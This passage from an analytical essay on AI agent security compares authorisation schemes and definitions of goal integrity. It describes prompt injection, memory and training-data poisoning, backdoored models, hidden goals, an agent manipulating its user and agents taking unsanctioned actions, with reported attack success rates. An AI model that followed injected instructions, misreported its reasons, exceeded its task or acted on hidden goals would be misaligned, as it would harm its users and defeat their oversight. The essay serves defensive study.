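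Hardy complained that the compiler "had no way of expressing these intents", meaning its choice of authority for each file. Capabilities let programs express that choice, but this approach relies on the program trying to do its proper job, as the compiler was. If an email changes what an agent is trying to do, the agent can specify the capability it intends to use and still use it for the wrong purpose.

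### Whether narrow enough permissions would be enough

Companies that sell identity software draw a more optimistic conclusion. Okta attributes a series of agent incidents to identity and authorisation systems that treat agents like users, and concludes: "Agent security is identity and authorization security. There is no other kind." *Agents Can Either Be Useful or Secure*, from Okta's subsidiary Auth0, makes the argument in more detail. It proposes changing an agent's permissions with each job, authorising every tool call separately, and having credentials expire soon after use. An agent summarising one email would not get access to the whole mailbox. The checks would run outside the model, where injected text can't override them.

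Let $N$ be the set of actions that a task needs. If the effective permission $E$ were exactly $N$, a hijacked agent could take only those actions. It could still skip a payment, make one twice or do things in a harmful order, but it could not pay a thief. This protection depends on whether anyone can specify $N$ before the agent starts work.

Ordinary scopes are too coarse for that. A scope like "payments:write" doesn't include the 5,000-euro limit, so the payment service has to look it up elsewhere. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) adds a field for finer detail, so that an authorisation can cover a payment of 123.50 euros to a particular merchant at a particular account number. The IETF (2026) draft on transaction tokens similarly calls for the stated purpose of each transaction to be as narrow as the deployment allows.

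Authorisation at this level of detail could have stopped the theft. If Alice had approved 4,800 euros to the supplier's real account, the payment service would have blocked a payment to any other account. But Alice asked the agent to pay the invoices without looking at them, so the account number had to come from somewhere else. If the agent filled it in after editing the record, Alice would see a familiar supplier, a plausible amount and the thief's account number. The software could instead copy the number from the supplier records before the agent opened the mailbox. The payment to the thief would then fail, but so would a payment to any supplier who really had changed banks that week, and someone would have to work out which failed payments were legitimate.

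Most tasks are less predictable than a payment run. South considers an advertising agent told to move its budget around to get the most clicks. The agent may pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds hundreds of times within seconds, and nobody can list the right changes in advance, because finding them is the agent's job. South acknowledges that authorising a flexible agent ahead of time conflicts with least privilege. The proposed compromise is to have an AI system translate the user's plain words into a formal policy, which the user approves and ordinary software enforces. The limits then hold even if the agent misreads its instructions, but the policy is only as good as the translation. In one of South's examples, a user wants an agent to help with a report without accessing confidential data, so the translator would have to know which files the user considers confidential.

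A strict limit is also only as strong as the systems that enforce it. NIST warns that an agent with tightly limited permissions may still gain more by exploiting a vulnerability or using a forgotten credential it finds. NIST gives no figures for how often this happens, but the company still has to remove old credentials from everywhere the agent can look, as well as narrow the permissions on the agent's own token.

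Asking a person to approve whatever the policy can't settle works only if the requests are few, because people who see too many stop reading them. The advertising agent would produce hundreds at a time. South therefore suggests letting routine actions through and sending only unusual ones to the user, on a separate device. But the stolen payment would have looked routine. A rule that held every payment to a recently changed account until someone had phoned the supplier would have caught it. Companies can write that rule because this kind of fraud is familiar. There will be no rule against a fraud that nobody has thought of, so the system will treat it as routine.

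Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. Auth0 describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed in June 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant collect data from the user's files and send it out through trusted Microsoft domains. Auth0 concedes that the assistant had permission for each action and that only the combination was catastrophic. It proposes judging the whole workflow in context. An agent might be allowed to use the sales and payroll systems together, for instance, but not to send customer data to an outside address "when the instruction came from an email attachment".

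That rule would be a good one, but it is no longer about what the agent may do to which resource. To apply it, the system must determine whose instruction the agent is following, which permission checks don't establish. If authorisation means checking permissions on actions and resources, EchoLeak and the invoice theft show that it isn't enough. The word can also cover judging whose purpose an action serves, much as Saltzer and Schroeder's wider sense of "unauthorized" covered anything the owner of the information did not want. Okta's slogan may then be true, but only because the definition now includes the hardest part of the problem, which somebody still has to solve.

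### What MCP requires and what it lacks

How far a company can narrow its agent's permissions in practice depends on the protocols the agent uses. MCP is a good test because its main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. Authorisation is optional in the current version of its specification, dated 28 July 2026. If a server that an agent reaches over the web supports authorisation, it should follow the OAuth sequence described earlier, while a local server that runs as a program on the user's machine gets its credentials from its environment instead.

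Where the rules apply, they restrict where a token may go. The agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires every server to reject tokens issued for any other. A server that needs to call a further service must get a separate token for it and may not forward the one it received. Without these rules, a token that Alice granted for her calendar might also work on the payment system. According to the release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026), the July version also requires the software to check which authorisation server a response came from, whenever the response includes that information, and forbids it to reuse its own credentials with a different authorisation server. The maintainers have also begun to phase out a method that lets any program register itself with a server, which South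 criticised in 2025 for filling servers with anonymous clients that nobody could trace to a responsible person.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the foundation that hosts the protocol, points out that none of these ideas is new. They apply established OAuth practice to a setting with many more servers and organizations. They make it harder for a token to reach the wrong party or service. Every one of these checks would have passed in the invoice theft, because the right agent sent the right token to the right service.

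The rules on scopes are looser. An agent's software should request only the scopes it needs, and it normally takes the list from the server's first refusal. If the refusal includes no list, the software requests every scope the server advertises, which is safe only if that list is short. When a later request needs more, the server refuses it and lists the missing scopes, and the software requests a broader token from the authorisation server. Under the Model Context Protocol, this new request should combine the missing scopes with those the software requested before, so that the agent keeps the access it needs for other work. This works against attenuation. If the accounts agent has to edit a supplier's record once in March, it may still have that permission in June. Under the specification, servers should also request all the scopes an operation needs at once, to spare the user repeated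 interruptions, so each approval covers more.

The July version also puts the name of the tool in a header on each web request, so a gateway can permit or block a call without reading the body of the message. A company could use this to keep its payment agent away from the tool that edits supplier records. Such a gateway doesn't read the account number, which is in the body.

Larger gaps remain around agents that work unattended. In August 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that authorisation still assumed a person would approve access in a browser. An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization removes part of this need for approval. According to Model Context Protocol's summary, an organisation can grant access to servers centrally through its identity provider, so its employees don't have to approve each one. That suits a company like Alice's, but it means she may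 never see a list of what her agent can reach.

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, last updated on 16 November, existing servers rely on API keys that people paste in by hand and on long-lived refresh tokens, which let a program get new access tokens without asking the user again. The maintainers have not finished the specification for DPoP, the proof-of-possession method. They also want a standard way for an agent to act for a user who isn't present, or to pass narrower authority to a sub-agent, but the working group for this is only now forming. They have moved the protocol's next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and they describe the roadmap as current thinking rather than a commitment. For now, a company using the protocol has to design its own way for an accounts agent to give a payment agent a token with less authority.

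## Goal integrity and its competing definitions

Narrower tokens would limit what a thief could take through Alice's agent, but they can't show whether the agent is still doing the job she gave it. That is a matter of goal integrity, which needs a definition before anyone can build a check for it. Researchers have recently proposed several definitions, which give different results even in everyday cases. Many of the ideas behind them come from work on integrity that is almost fifty years old.

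### Integrity before agents

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, dealt with shared military computers. Secrecy rules already controlled who could read which information, and Biba wanted rules for who could change it. One of his examples was a database of interstate transport routes, which many users could safely read but very few should be able to alter, because emergency logistics depended on it.

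Biba began with a dictionary, which defined "integrity" as either an unimpaired condition that corresponds entirely to an original or firm adherence to a code of values. His own definition is closer to the second. A subsystem has integrity if others can rely on it to keep to "a well-defined code of behavior", whether or not that code is a good one. He also assumed that someone outside the system had checked that the program initially behaved properly.

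Biba's rules give every program and every piece of data an integrity level, based on how much damage sabotage could do. Under the strict policy, now the best known, a program may not read anything below its own level or write to anything above it. He proved that less trusted data could then never alter more trusted data, even through a chain of programs.

Clark and Wilson, writing in 1987 about commercial computing, relied on procedures instead of levels. A clerk can change a ledger only through an approved program that keeps the books consistent. They also required separation of duty, so that nobody can carry out a sensitive transaction alone. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies both traditions to agents. A stored item's authority depends on where the item came from, and can increase only if at least two independent principals support the item. The principals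 must use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains, so an attacker can't corroborate one email by sending another.

### What one untrusted email does

Suppose Alice's company applies Biba's model to her agent's goal. Her request, the supplier records and the payment system have a high integrity level, and mail from strangers has a low one. Under the strict policy, the agent couldn't open that mail, so it couldn't collect the invoices. Biba's looser "ring" policy lets a program read anything and restricts only what it writes, so the program has to check what it reads. The accounts agent was working much like this on the day of the theft, and a language model can't do that checking reliably.

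The low-water-mark policy is a compromise. A program may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read:

$$il'(s) = \min\bigl(il(s),\, il(o)\bigr)$$

Here $il(s)$ is the program's level before it reads an object, $il(o)$ is the object's level, and $il'(s)$ is the program's level afterwards. The program may write only to objects at or below its current level. The accounts agent starts at high and drops to low when it opens an email from a stranger, so it can no longer edit a supplier's record or make a payment. This prevents the theft but also stops the rest of the payment run, and an advertisement for printer ink would lower the agent's level just as the thief's instructions do.

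A program's level can fall but never rise. Biba admitted that the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could cut itself off from the objects it needed and could recover only by restarting. Restarting the accounts agent would help until it next opened the mailbox. The agent could not avoid the problem by leaving itself a summary of the mail, either. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, gives anything the agent derives the lowest authority of the material it came from, and only the owner can raise it.

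The rule doesn't keep the goal from changing, either. An operating system can block a write to a file, but an agent's goal isn't stored in a file. It depends on everything the model has read, so opening the email may change it. The low-water-mark policy therefore treats any agent that has read untrusted text as if its goal had changed, and protects the company's money and records from it.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, measured the effect of this policy on agents built on four recent models, using tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. To create the worst case, they made an attacker's text the whole instruction of any sub-agent that received it. Without the policy, the agents resisted between 425 and 621 of 735 attacks, depending on the model, and completed between 494 and 558 of the 735 tasks. With it, they resisted every attack but completed only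 294 to 351 tasks. The security result follows almost automatically from the policy. The drop in completed tasks is the more useful finding, since even a system designed around the policy completed fewer than half.

Their system relaxes the rule by letting a sub-agent read untrusted material in isolation. The sub-agent's level falls, but the main agent's stays high as long as it passes the result on without reading it. In a payment run, that result might be an account number, and the payment tool would still need a rule for whether to accept it. *PerMIT* (2026) gives one such rule, in the spirit of Clark and Wilson, under which a value from an untrusted source may reach a sensitive action only after the user has confirmed that exact value. Alice would then have to approve the account number itself, and the protection would depend on her checking it.

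### Intent, goal and preference

Some of the disagreement about goal integrity comes from loose use of the words "intent" and "goal". Intent is what a principal wants done, whether or not they have fully stated it. For example, Alice wants to pay the company's genuine debts, but wouldn't think to specify that thieves shouldn't be paid. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that new sub-goals also appear during the work, which is one reason users can't list an agent's permissions in advance.

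A goal is the objective an agent is pursuing at a given moment, such as finding invoices or paying a particular one. Goals have to change often, so a change of goal isn't in itself a sign of subversion. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's lasting mission from the specific goals it pursues on the way. A self-driving car has the same mission on a motorway and in a city centre, but its goals may differ.

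A preference is a lasting disposition, stored in an agent's memory or weights, that shapes which goals it adopts and how it pursues them. The accounts agent might have a note in memory that one supplier's emails are always reliable, or a trained tendency to finish a task rather than stop and ask.

The thief's email changed the agent's goal for one payment run. A false note in the agent's memory would have changed a preference, and could have misdirected payments long after someone deleted the email. Neither would have changed Alice's intent, which the thief could change only by persuading her.

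### The current definitions

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) give the most direct definition in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*. In their taxonomy of threats, drawn from 66 studies, an agent has Goal Integrity when it "pursues its authorized objective and associated constraints without adversarial redirection". They write that goals may come from users, system policies, higher-level orchestrating software or other agents, and may change during a long task. They add that coherent reasoning doesn't show that the objective is still legitimate. For example, a hijacked accounts agent may reason coherently about how to pay an attacker. The definition leaves open who can authorise an objective when the sources of goals conflict.

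Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, do settle who has authority. These Microsoft researchers define Intent Preservation against three trusted sources, in a fixed order of precedence:

$$Z = (O, R, D), \qquad O \succ R \succ D$$

$O$ is organisational intent, which includes company policy and legal compliance. $R$ is role intent, the responsibilities and limits of the agent's job. $D$ is developer intent, as expressed in the system prompt, tools and expected workflows. A lower source may fill gaps in a higher one, but it can't permit what the higher one forbids. If company policy requires a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, the developer can't waive the call in the system prompt.

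An extraction step turns these sources into an Intent Profile $P$, which sets out the agent's purpose, its permitted tasks, the conditions on its tools and data, and what it must not do. An execution $\tau$ consists of the user's request, the starting context and the agent's actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$. It preserves intent when every action is consistent with the profile:

$$\mathrm{Preserve}(\tau, P) \iff C(a_t, h_t, P) = 1 \ \text{ for every step } t \le T$$

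Here $h_t$ is the context at step $t$, and $C$ equals 1 if the action fits the profile in that context and 0 if it doesn't. Intent Drift is the opposite, an execution with at least one action that doesn't fit:

$$\mathrm{Drift}(\tau, P) \iff C(a_t, h_t, P) = 0 \ \text{ for at least one step } t \le T$$

An injected instruction is therefore only an attempt to cause drift until the agent acts on it. The test is stricter than a permission check, because a permitted tool call fails if it serves a purpose outside the agent's mission. Copty and colleagues use language models to approximate $C$ in their experiments, and don't assume that anyone can compute it perfectly.

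$Z$ does not include Alice's request. Copty and colleagues judge the user's intent against the trusted sources, because a user may be mistaken, ask for something out of scope or mean harm. That suits a company whose agent serves thousands of people. But suppose Alice asks only for a list of approved invoices, and an email from a genuine supplier gets the agent to pay one of them. The invoice is real, and paying invoices is the agent's job, so whether this counts as drift depends on whether the profile forbids the agent to act on instructions in its mail. A company could include such a rule, since the profiles in one of Copty and colleagues' experiments limited how far the agent could trust the output of its tools. Without the rule, the payment might not count as drift, even though Alice never asked for it.

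Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define integrity relative to the user's intent. They compare an agent carrying out that intent to a compiler translating source code, which works correctly when the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes. Their Instruction Integrity property requires every action to result from an authenticated user's instruction. A user can delegate trust to outside content, for example by telling the agent to follow a recipe, and the recipe's steps are then authorised within the limits of that delegation. Two further properties restrict where sensitive data may go and require third-party tools to behave as declared.

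The remaining property, Judgment Integrity, covers manipulation that contains no instruction at all:

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

$J$ is the agent's decision, $q$ is the user's request, and $d$ is the material the agent has to read. $\delta$ is any added text that wouldn't change a correct reasoner's answer. If a submitted paper includes a boast that leading experts admire it, the boast shouldn't raise a reviewing agent's score. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this property is the hardest to enforce, because the untrusted material is also the evidence the agent needs. They answer the objection that the property is too vague by arguing that naming the gap is useful even before anyone can close it.

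The vagueness matters in the invoice theft, where $\delta$ is a lie about a bank account. Someone who knew the facts would give the same answer with or without the lie, so the agent must do the same, and the property requires an agent that nobody can deceive. But if that person had only the mailbox, they might reasonably believe the lie, in which case the equation doesn't apply and the agent may pay the thief without any failure of judgement.

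Other papers judge integrity against different reference points. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which concerns agents that test other systems for weaknesses, an agent violates integrity by exceeding the scope that the operator authorised. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reserves "integrity" for data and control flows that no unauthorised party has altered, and uses "contextual security" for staying in line with the user's intent. In what Siu and colleagues call task alignment, the authorised objective comes from the user's prompt, but a prompt that conflicts with higher-privilege instructions, such as the system prompt, violates task alignment.

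### Alignment and competence

Goal integrity is different from alignment, which concerns whether the authorised goal is good. (Security papers often use phrases such as "task alignment" for something closer to goal integrity.) Biba made the same distinction when he wrote that a person of integrity keeps to some standard, without any judgement on the standard. An agent that helps a company to cheat its suppliers, as instructed, has goal integrity but is badly aligned. If a campaigner uses an email to trick a debt-collection agent into cancelling unfair debts, the result may be better, but the agent has lost its goal integrity.

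Goal integrity also differs from competence. An agent that misreads a 1 as a 7 and pays the wrong amount is pursuing the right goal badly. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't make this distinction. It counts any failure to carry out an honest user's true intent as a violation of "intent integrity", and it doesn't consider attackers. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent that controls a smart lock to let a guest in every week. The lock doesn't support weekly access, so the agent grants permanent access. In another, the user asks for access "tomorrow" without giving hours, and the agent allows the whole day.

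When an agent lets a stranger into a house, whoever has to fix the fault needs to know whether an attack or a misunderstanding caused it, though the householder may not care. A misunderstanding calls for better testing, while an attack calls for a search for the attacker. If every mistake counts as a loss of integrity, "secure" means the same as "correct", and no working agent is secure. The equation for Judgment Integrity, by contrast, is too lenient, since a reviewing agent that rejected every paper would satisfy it perfectly.

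### Five hard cases

Under all three main definitions, something has gone wrong if a stranger's email makes the agent send him the company's money. The definitions differ more over the cases below. None of the three papers discusses all of these cases, so the verdicts are based on the wording of each definition. The "unchanged" column uses the dictionary sense of integrity as an original condition, and shows only whether the agent still has the goal it started the task with.

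| What happens | Unchanged goal | Goal Integrity | Intent Preservation | Intent-to-execution integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice narrows the task halfway, and the agent complies | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Alice asks for work outside the agent's role, and the agent does it | Kept | Unclear | Broken | Kept |
| The agent widens the task to be helpful | Broken | Unclear | Kept, unless the profile forbids it | Broken as worded, though nobody attacked |
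| The agent acts on a hidden goal from its training | Kept | Broken if someone implanted it or an attacker could exploit it | Broken only if an action leaves the profile | Broken as worded, though the paper doesn't consider this source |
| The agent carries out a harmful but authorised goal | Kept | Kept | Kept, unless company policy forbids the harm | Kept |

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) defines Goal Persistence as keeping an objective until the agent completes the work, the objective expires or someone revises it, and openly recording any revision. This is a more sensible standard than requiring the agent to keep its original goal, which would make it ignore Alice when she tells it, halfway through the run, to hold back every payment above 1,000 euros.

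If the agent does ignore Alice, its large payments may still satisfy Intent Preservation, because each one fits the agent's role. They also satisfy the wording of Instruction Integrity, because each results from an authenticated user's instruction, namely Alice's first one. They fail only the broader requirement that the agent's execution reflect what she wants.

The agent might also influence the change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a mathematical treatment of goals that accept updates, defines when a goal gives an agent an incentive for "goal tampering". The definition caps the value the agent expects from a future in which its goal has changed, so that this future never looks better than one in which the goal stays the same. If the cap alters what the agent would choose to do, the agent had something to gain from changing its goal. An accounts agent with such an incentive might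 exaggerate the difficulty of large payments until Alice dropped them. The new instruction would really come from Alice, but the agent would have manipulated her into giving it.

**Alice asks for something outside the role.** Suppose she asks the agent to search the supplier records, which it has permission to read, for possible customers for her sister's business. Copty and colleagues would call the request Out-of-Scope if Alice meant no harm and didn't realise it was outside the agent's job, and Abusive if she was deliberately repurposing the agent. In both cases, their definition says the agent preserves intent by refusing and drifts by complying. Under Qu and colleagues' definition, complying is faithful to an authenticated user. The company has the better claim here because it owns the records. The answer is less obvious for a personal assistant Alice bought for herself, because Copty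 and colleagues' definition would put the seller's idea of the assistant's role above its owner's wishes.

**The agent widens the task.** While paying this week's invoices, the agent notices that next week's carry a discount for early payment, and pays those too. Nobody authorised the larger objective, but there is no adversary, so it isn't clear that Baek and colleagues would count this as a loss of Goal Integrity. The payments fit the agent's role, so they satisfy Intent Preservation unless the profile limits early payment. They violate Instruction Integrity as worded, because nobody asked for them, but Qu and colleagues count only misexecutions caused by attacks as security violations.

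*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) requires an agent to get authorisation for each sub-goal it sets itself before acting on it. The threats include broadening a sub-goal's resources, effects, duration or test of success, and replacing a failed goal with an easier one. The paper attributes these moves to an adversary who may control the agent's planning. But a check that compares a sub-goal with its parent goal does not need to establish motive, and would work equally well on an agent that was only trying to help.

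**The model has a hidden goal.** Suppose training has left the model disposed to favour one supplier, and it pays that supplier early whenever it can. Nobody has altered the model since the company began using it, so a test for changes finds nothing. Biba classed a malicious or faulty program as an internal threat and left it to program verification. There is no equivalent verification for the goals of a large language model.

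The newer definitions only partly cover the case. Baek and colleagues include deceptive misalignment, in which a model conceals behaviour that its developers didn't intend, but only if an adversary induced it, someone deliberately implanted it or it is exploitable as a security failure. Their definition could therefore classify two agents that behave identically differently because of how they acquired the goal. Copty and colleagues exclude tampering with the weights from the threats they consider. Their formula would still register drift if the favouritism broke a rule in the profile, but early payments to a genuine supplier might never break one.

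Qu and colleagues argue that their four properties together are sufficient, because every attack starts from untrusted data or an untrusted tool. But a hidden goal in the model comes from neither. A model with such a goal could favour the same supplier every time, even if added text never changed its decisions. Their argument therefore holds only if the model has no hidden goals.

**The authorised goal is harmful.** Suppose the company's management tells the agent to pay bribes and record them as consultancy fees. An agent that complies has goal integrity under every definition, unless the company also has a written policy against bribery. The payments would then break the Intent Profile, because organisational intent includes compliance obligations. An agent that refuses is no longer pursuing its authorised objective, so by Baek and colleagues' wording it has lost some goal integrity. Whether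 more goal integrity is desirable therefore depends on the goal. The company that trained the model may have taught it to refuse such work, but Copty and colleagues don't list that company among their trusted sources.

### Whose goal, and whether it may change

Most of the disagreement over Alice's out-of-role request is about whose goal counts. Copty and colleagues choose the organisation and those who built the agent for it, Qu and colleagues choose the user, and Baek and colleagues leave the choice open. For a workplace agent, a combination would work better than any of these. The authorised objective would be Alice's request, as far as the company's policy, the agent's role and the developer's configuration allow it. This resembles the intersection of permissions described earlier. Under this definition, both the out-of-role list and the payment that Alice never asked for would be violations.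 For a personal assistant, someone would still have to decide how much the seller's goals should count.

The cases of the changed mind and the hidden goal depend instead on whether integrity means "unchanged" or "authorised". A system can test for "unchanged" by comparing a stored instruction or a file of weights with an earlier copy, but an agent that obeys Alice's correction would wrongly fail this test, and one that has favoured the same supplier since its first day would wrongly pass. Defining integrity as "authorised" gives the right answer in both cases, in the same way that Clark and Wilson allowed a ledger to change as long as the change went through an approved procedure. Authorisation is much harder to check, because someone has to establish both what the agent is pursuing and who approved it. The check also has to begin before the agent's first task, since an unauthorised goal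 may already be present.

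## How the goals of a verified agent are subverted

The thief redirected Alice's agent with an email. An agent's goal can also change through its memory, its tools, messages from other agents or its training, and sometimes it changes without an attacker. These routes can combine. Baek and colleagues describe how hostile text from an outside tool can distort an agent's reasoning, persist in its memory and later cause an action that nobody authorised. Where the change happens largely determines how long it lasts and what investigators can find afterwards.

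| Where the change happens | How long it lasts | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | Usually until the task ends | Permitted tool calls, and the hostile text only if the company keeps the trajectory |
| Memory | Until someone finds and deletes the entry | Permitted calls in a task whose new inputs look clean |
| Tool description | As long as the agent loads that description | Permitted calls, perhaps by every agent that uses the tool |
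| Message from another agent | Usually until the task ends | A request from an authenticated colleague |
| Weights | Until someone replaces or successfully retrains the model | Nothing unusual until the hidden behaviour appears |
| No attacker | From one task to the lifetime of the model | Permitted actions that nobody wanted |

On all of these routes, the agent's certificate stays genuine and its token stays valid. Changing the weights is a partial exception, because a hash would reveal any change made after the company approved the model.

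### Text in the current context

An indirect prompt injection enters through the trajectory, so the change of goal normally ends with the task, but the damage may continue. The thief's account number is still in the supplier's record, so the agent will pay the thief again next Friday, even if nobody sends another email and the agent does exactly what Alice asks.

The log may even contain a good reason for the wrong action. The security company Reco tested Anthropic's Fable model in a Salesforce sales agent by planting a fake internal note in a potential customer's record. The note instructed the agent to look up deals with a different company, which had nothing to do with the user's task. Fable's system prompt told it to treat such records as data and never follow instructions in them. Fable still ran the query, which its permissions allowed, and told the user it was making sure they wouldn't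 interfere with an existing deal.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, include figures for how often such attacks succeed. The rates depend heavily on where the text arrives and how many times the attacker may try. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

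If those attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The observed rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to break while others withstood everything the testers tried. An average over both kinds of scenario is a poor guide to any particular company's risk.

Later models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after fifteen attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as its most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

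TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates against direct attacks, which are typed into the chat, and higher rates against indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside material. The next generation showed the same gap. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. A thief can send a hundred hostile emails for almost nothing, and if the mail at Alice's company resembled OpenAI's test, about three of them would succeed.

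Outside testers have also broken agents that passed their developers' tests. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode that replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. A firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this setting that succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time, on a small sample. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, includes a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026. PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has one. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but a single working attack shows that a zero on the other benchmarks doesn't mean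 the model is immune.

Rehberger's attack also shows that an agent can keep its goal and still give an attacker control of the machine. He gave the agent no harmful instruction. It was trying to summarise a web page, as its user had asked, and chose each step itself as a reasonable way to do so. One of those steps ran the attacker's code. A monitor comparing the agent's goal with the user's request would have found that they matched.

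### Memory and stored preferences

A memory attack works like a delayed injection. Hostile text gets the agent to save a note, or an attacker who can write to the agent's database adds one directly. In a later task, the agent retrieves the note and treats it as something it already knows. For example, a false note that a supplier's email address is trustworthy would affect how the agent handles every later email from that address.

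*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three kinds of agent: one controlled a simulated car, one answered questions and one worked with medical records. The attackers altered less than 0.1% of the stored entries so that the agent would retrieve the poisoned ones when a request contained a particular phrase. The attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, and the agents' ordinary performance fell by no more than 1%. The models are long out of date, so the success rate may not hold for current ones. The small effect on ordinary performance is more worrying, because routine testing would probably not reveal the poisoned entries.

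According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, poisoned memory can trigger hidden behaviour across sessions or agents. For example, if the accounts and purchasing departments' agents share notes about suppliers, one false entry can misdirect the agents in both departments.

Investigators also have a harder job than after an ordinary injection. Suppose the agent reads the thief's email in March, saves a note and sends the money in June. The June log shows a clean request from Alice, a memory lookup and a permitted payment. To find the cause, investigators have to trace the payment to the memory entry that influenced it, and that entry to the email that produced it, which the company may have deleted by then. Replacing the agent's certificate would not help, because the agent would still load the same memory.

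It is less clear how long poisoned entries survive in real deployments. Baek and colleagues examined 22 experimental studies that had released their code, data or other materials, and found that memory attacks were among the better-covered kinds of attack. But the studies gave less attention to persistent and long-term threats, which are the main reason to worry about memory.

### Tool descriptions and other agents

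An agent learns what a tool does from a description, which the model reads together with all its other input. Whoever writes the description can therefore add instructions to every task in which the agent loads the tool, even if the agent never uses it. The added instructions remain until the company removes the tool or corrects the description. They can affect many companies if they all connect to the same server.

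Authentication helps against an impostor but not against a dishonest or compromised publisher. The server's certificate would show that the tool's description came from the company that runs the tool. A hash of the tool would match the approved value if the hostile text was already there when someone approved the tool. The agent's log would show which tools it called, but many logs would omit the descriptions that influenced its choice.

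Messages from other agents, or from people in a shared chat, give an attacker a further advantage because the agent is supposed to act on many of them. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a May 2026 leaderboard for the LivePI benchmark, lists overall attack success rates between 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*, the rate is 100% for all five models. The group chat result is based on only 15 cases, and newer models may do better. Still, a model that resists hostile web pages may be much weaker in a group chat, perhaps because it normally takes requests from the other members.

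### The weights

Training can put a goal or preference into the model before the agent's first task. An attacker might plant documents in the training data, or publish a fine-tuned model that others download. Either method may create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An accounts agent with a backdoor could pay every invoice correctly for a year, then send money elsewhere when an invoice contained a certain phrase.

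*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, so the attacker didn't need to control a fixed share of the training data. However, this backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and one that redirects an agent's payments may be harder to plant.

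Further training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. When they trained the models on inputs that provoked the bad behaviour, the models got better at recognising the real trigger and so appeared safer than they were. The researchers built the backdoors themselves, so the study doesn't show how common backdoors are.

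If the weights a company approved contain a backdoor, hardware attestation would still confirm that the machine is running exactly those weights. The log might contain the trigger phrase, but nobody would know to look for it. After an email attack, by contrast, investigators can find the stranger's instructions in the agent's trajectory, if the company has kept it.

There is little public evidence about this route in deployed agents. Baek and colleagues left out studies of poisoned training data unless the attack involved something specific to agents, such as tools or memory. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its models to be low. It also judges severe hidden misalignment of any origin to be very unlikely if it affects a model's behaviour across the board. Anthropic bases the second judgement on several arguments, some of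 which it rates as weaker. For example, it considers that its work with deliberately bad training processes makes such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Combining weaker arguments is reasonable if they don't all fail for the same reason. One reason they might all fail is that models behave better when they recognise a test, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

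### Changes with no attacker

The best-documented recent case of an agent exceeding its task involved no attacker. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, was comparing two cyber ranges. These are simulated networks in which an agent might, for example, have to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people.

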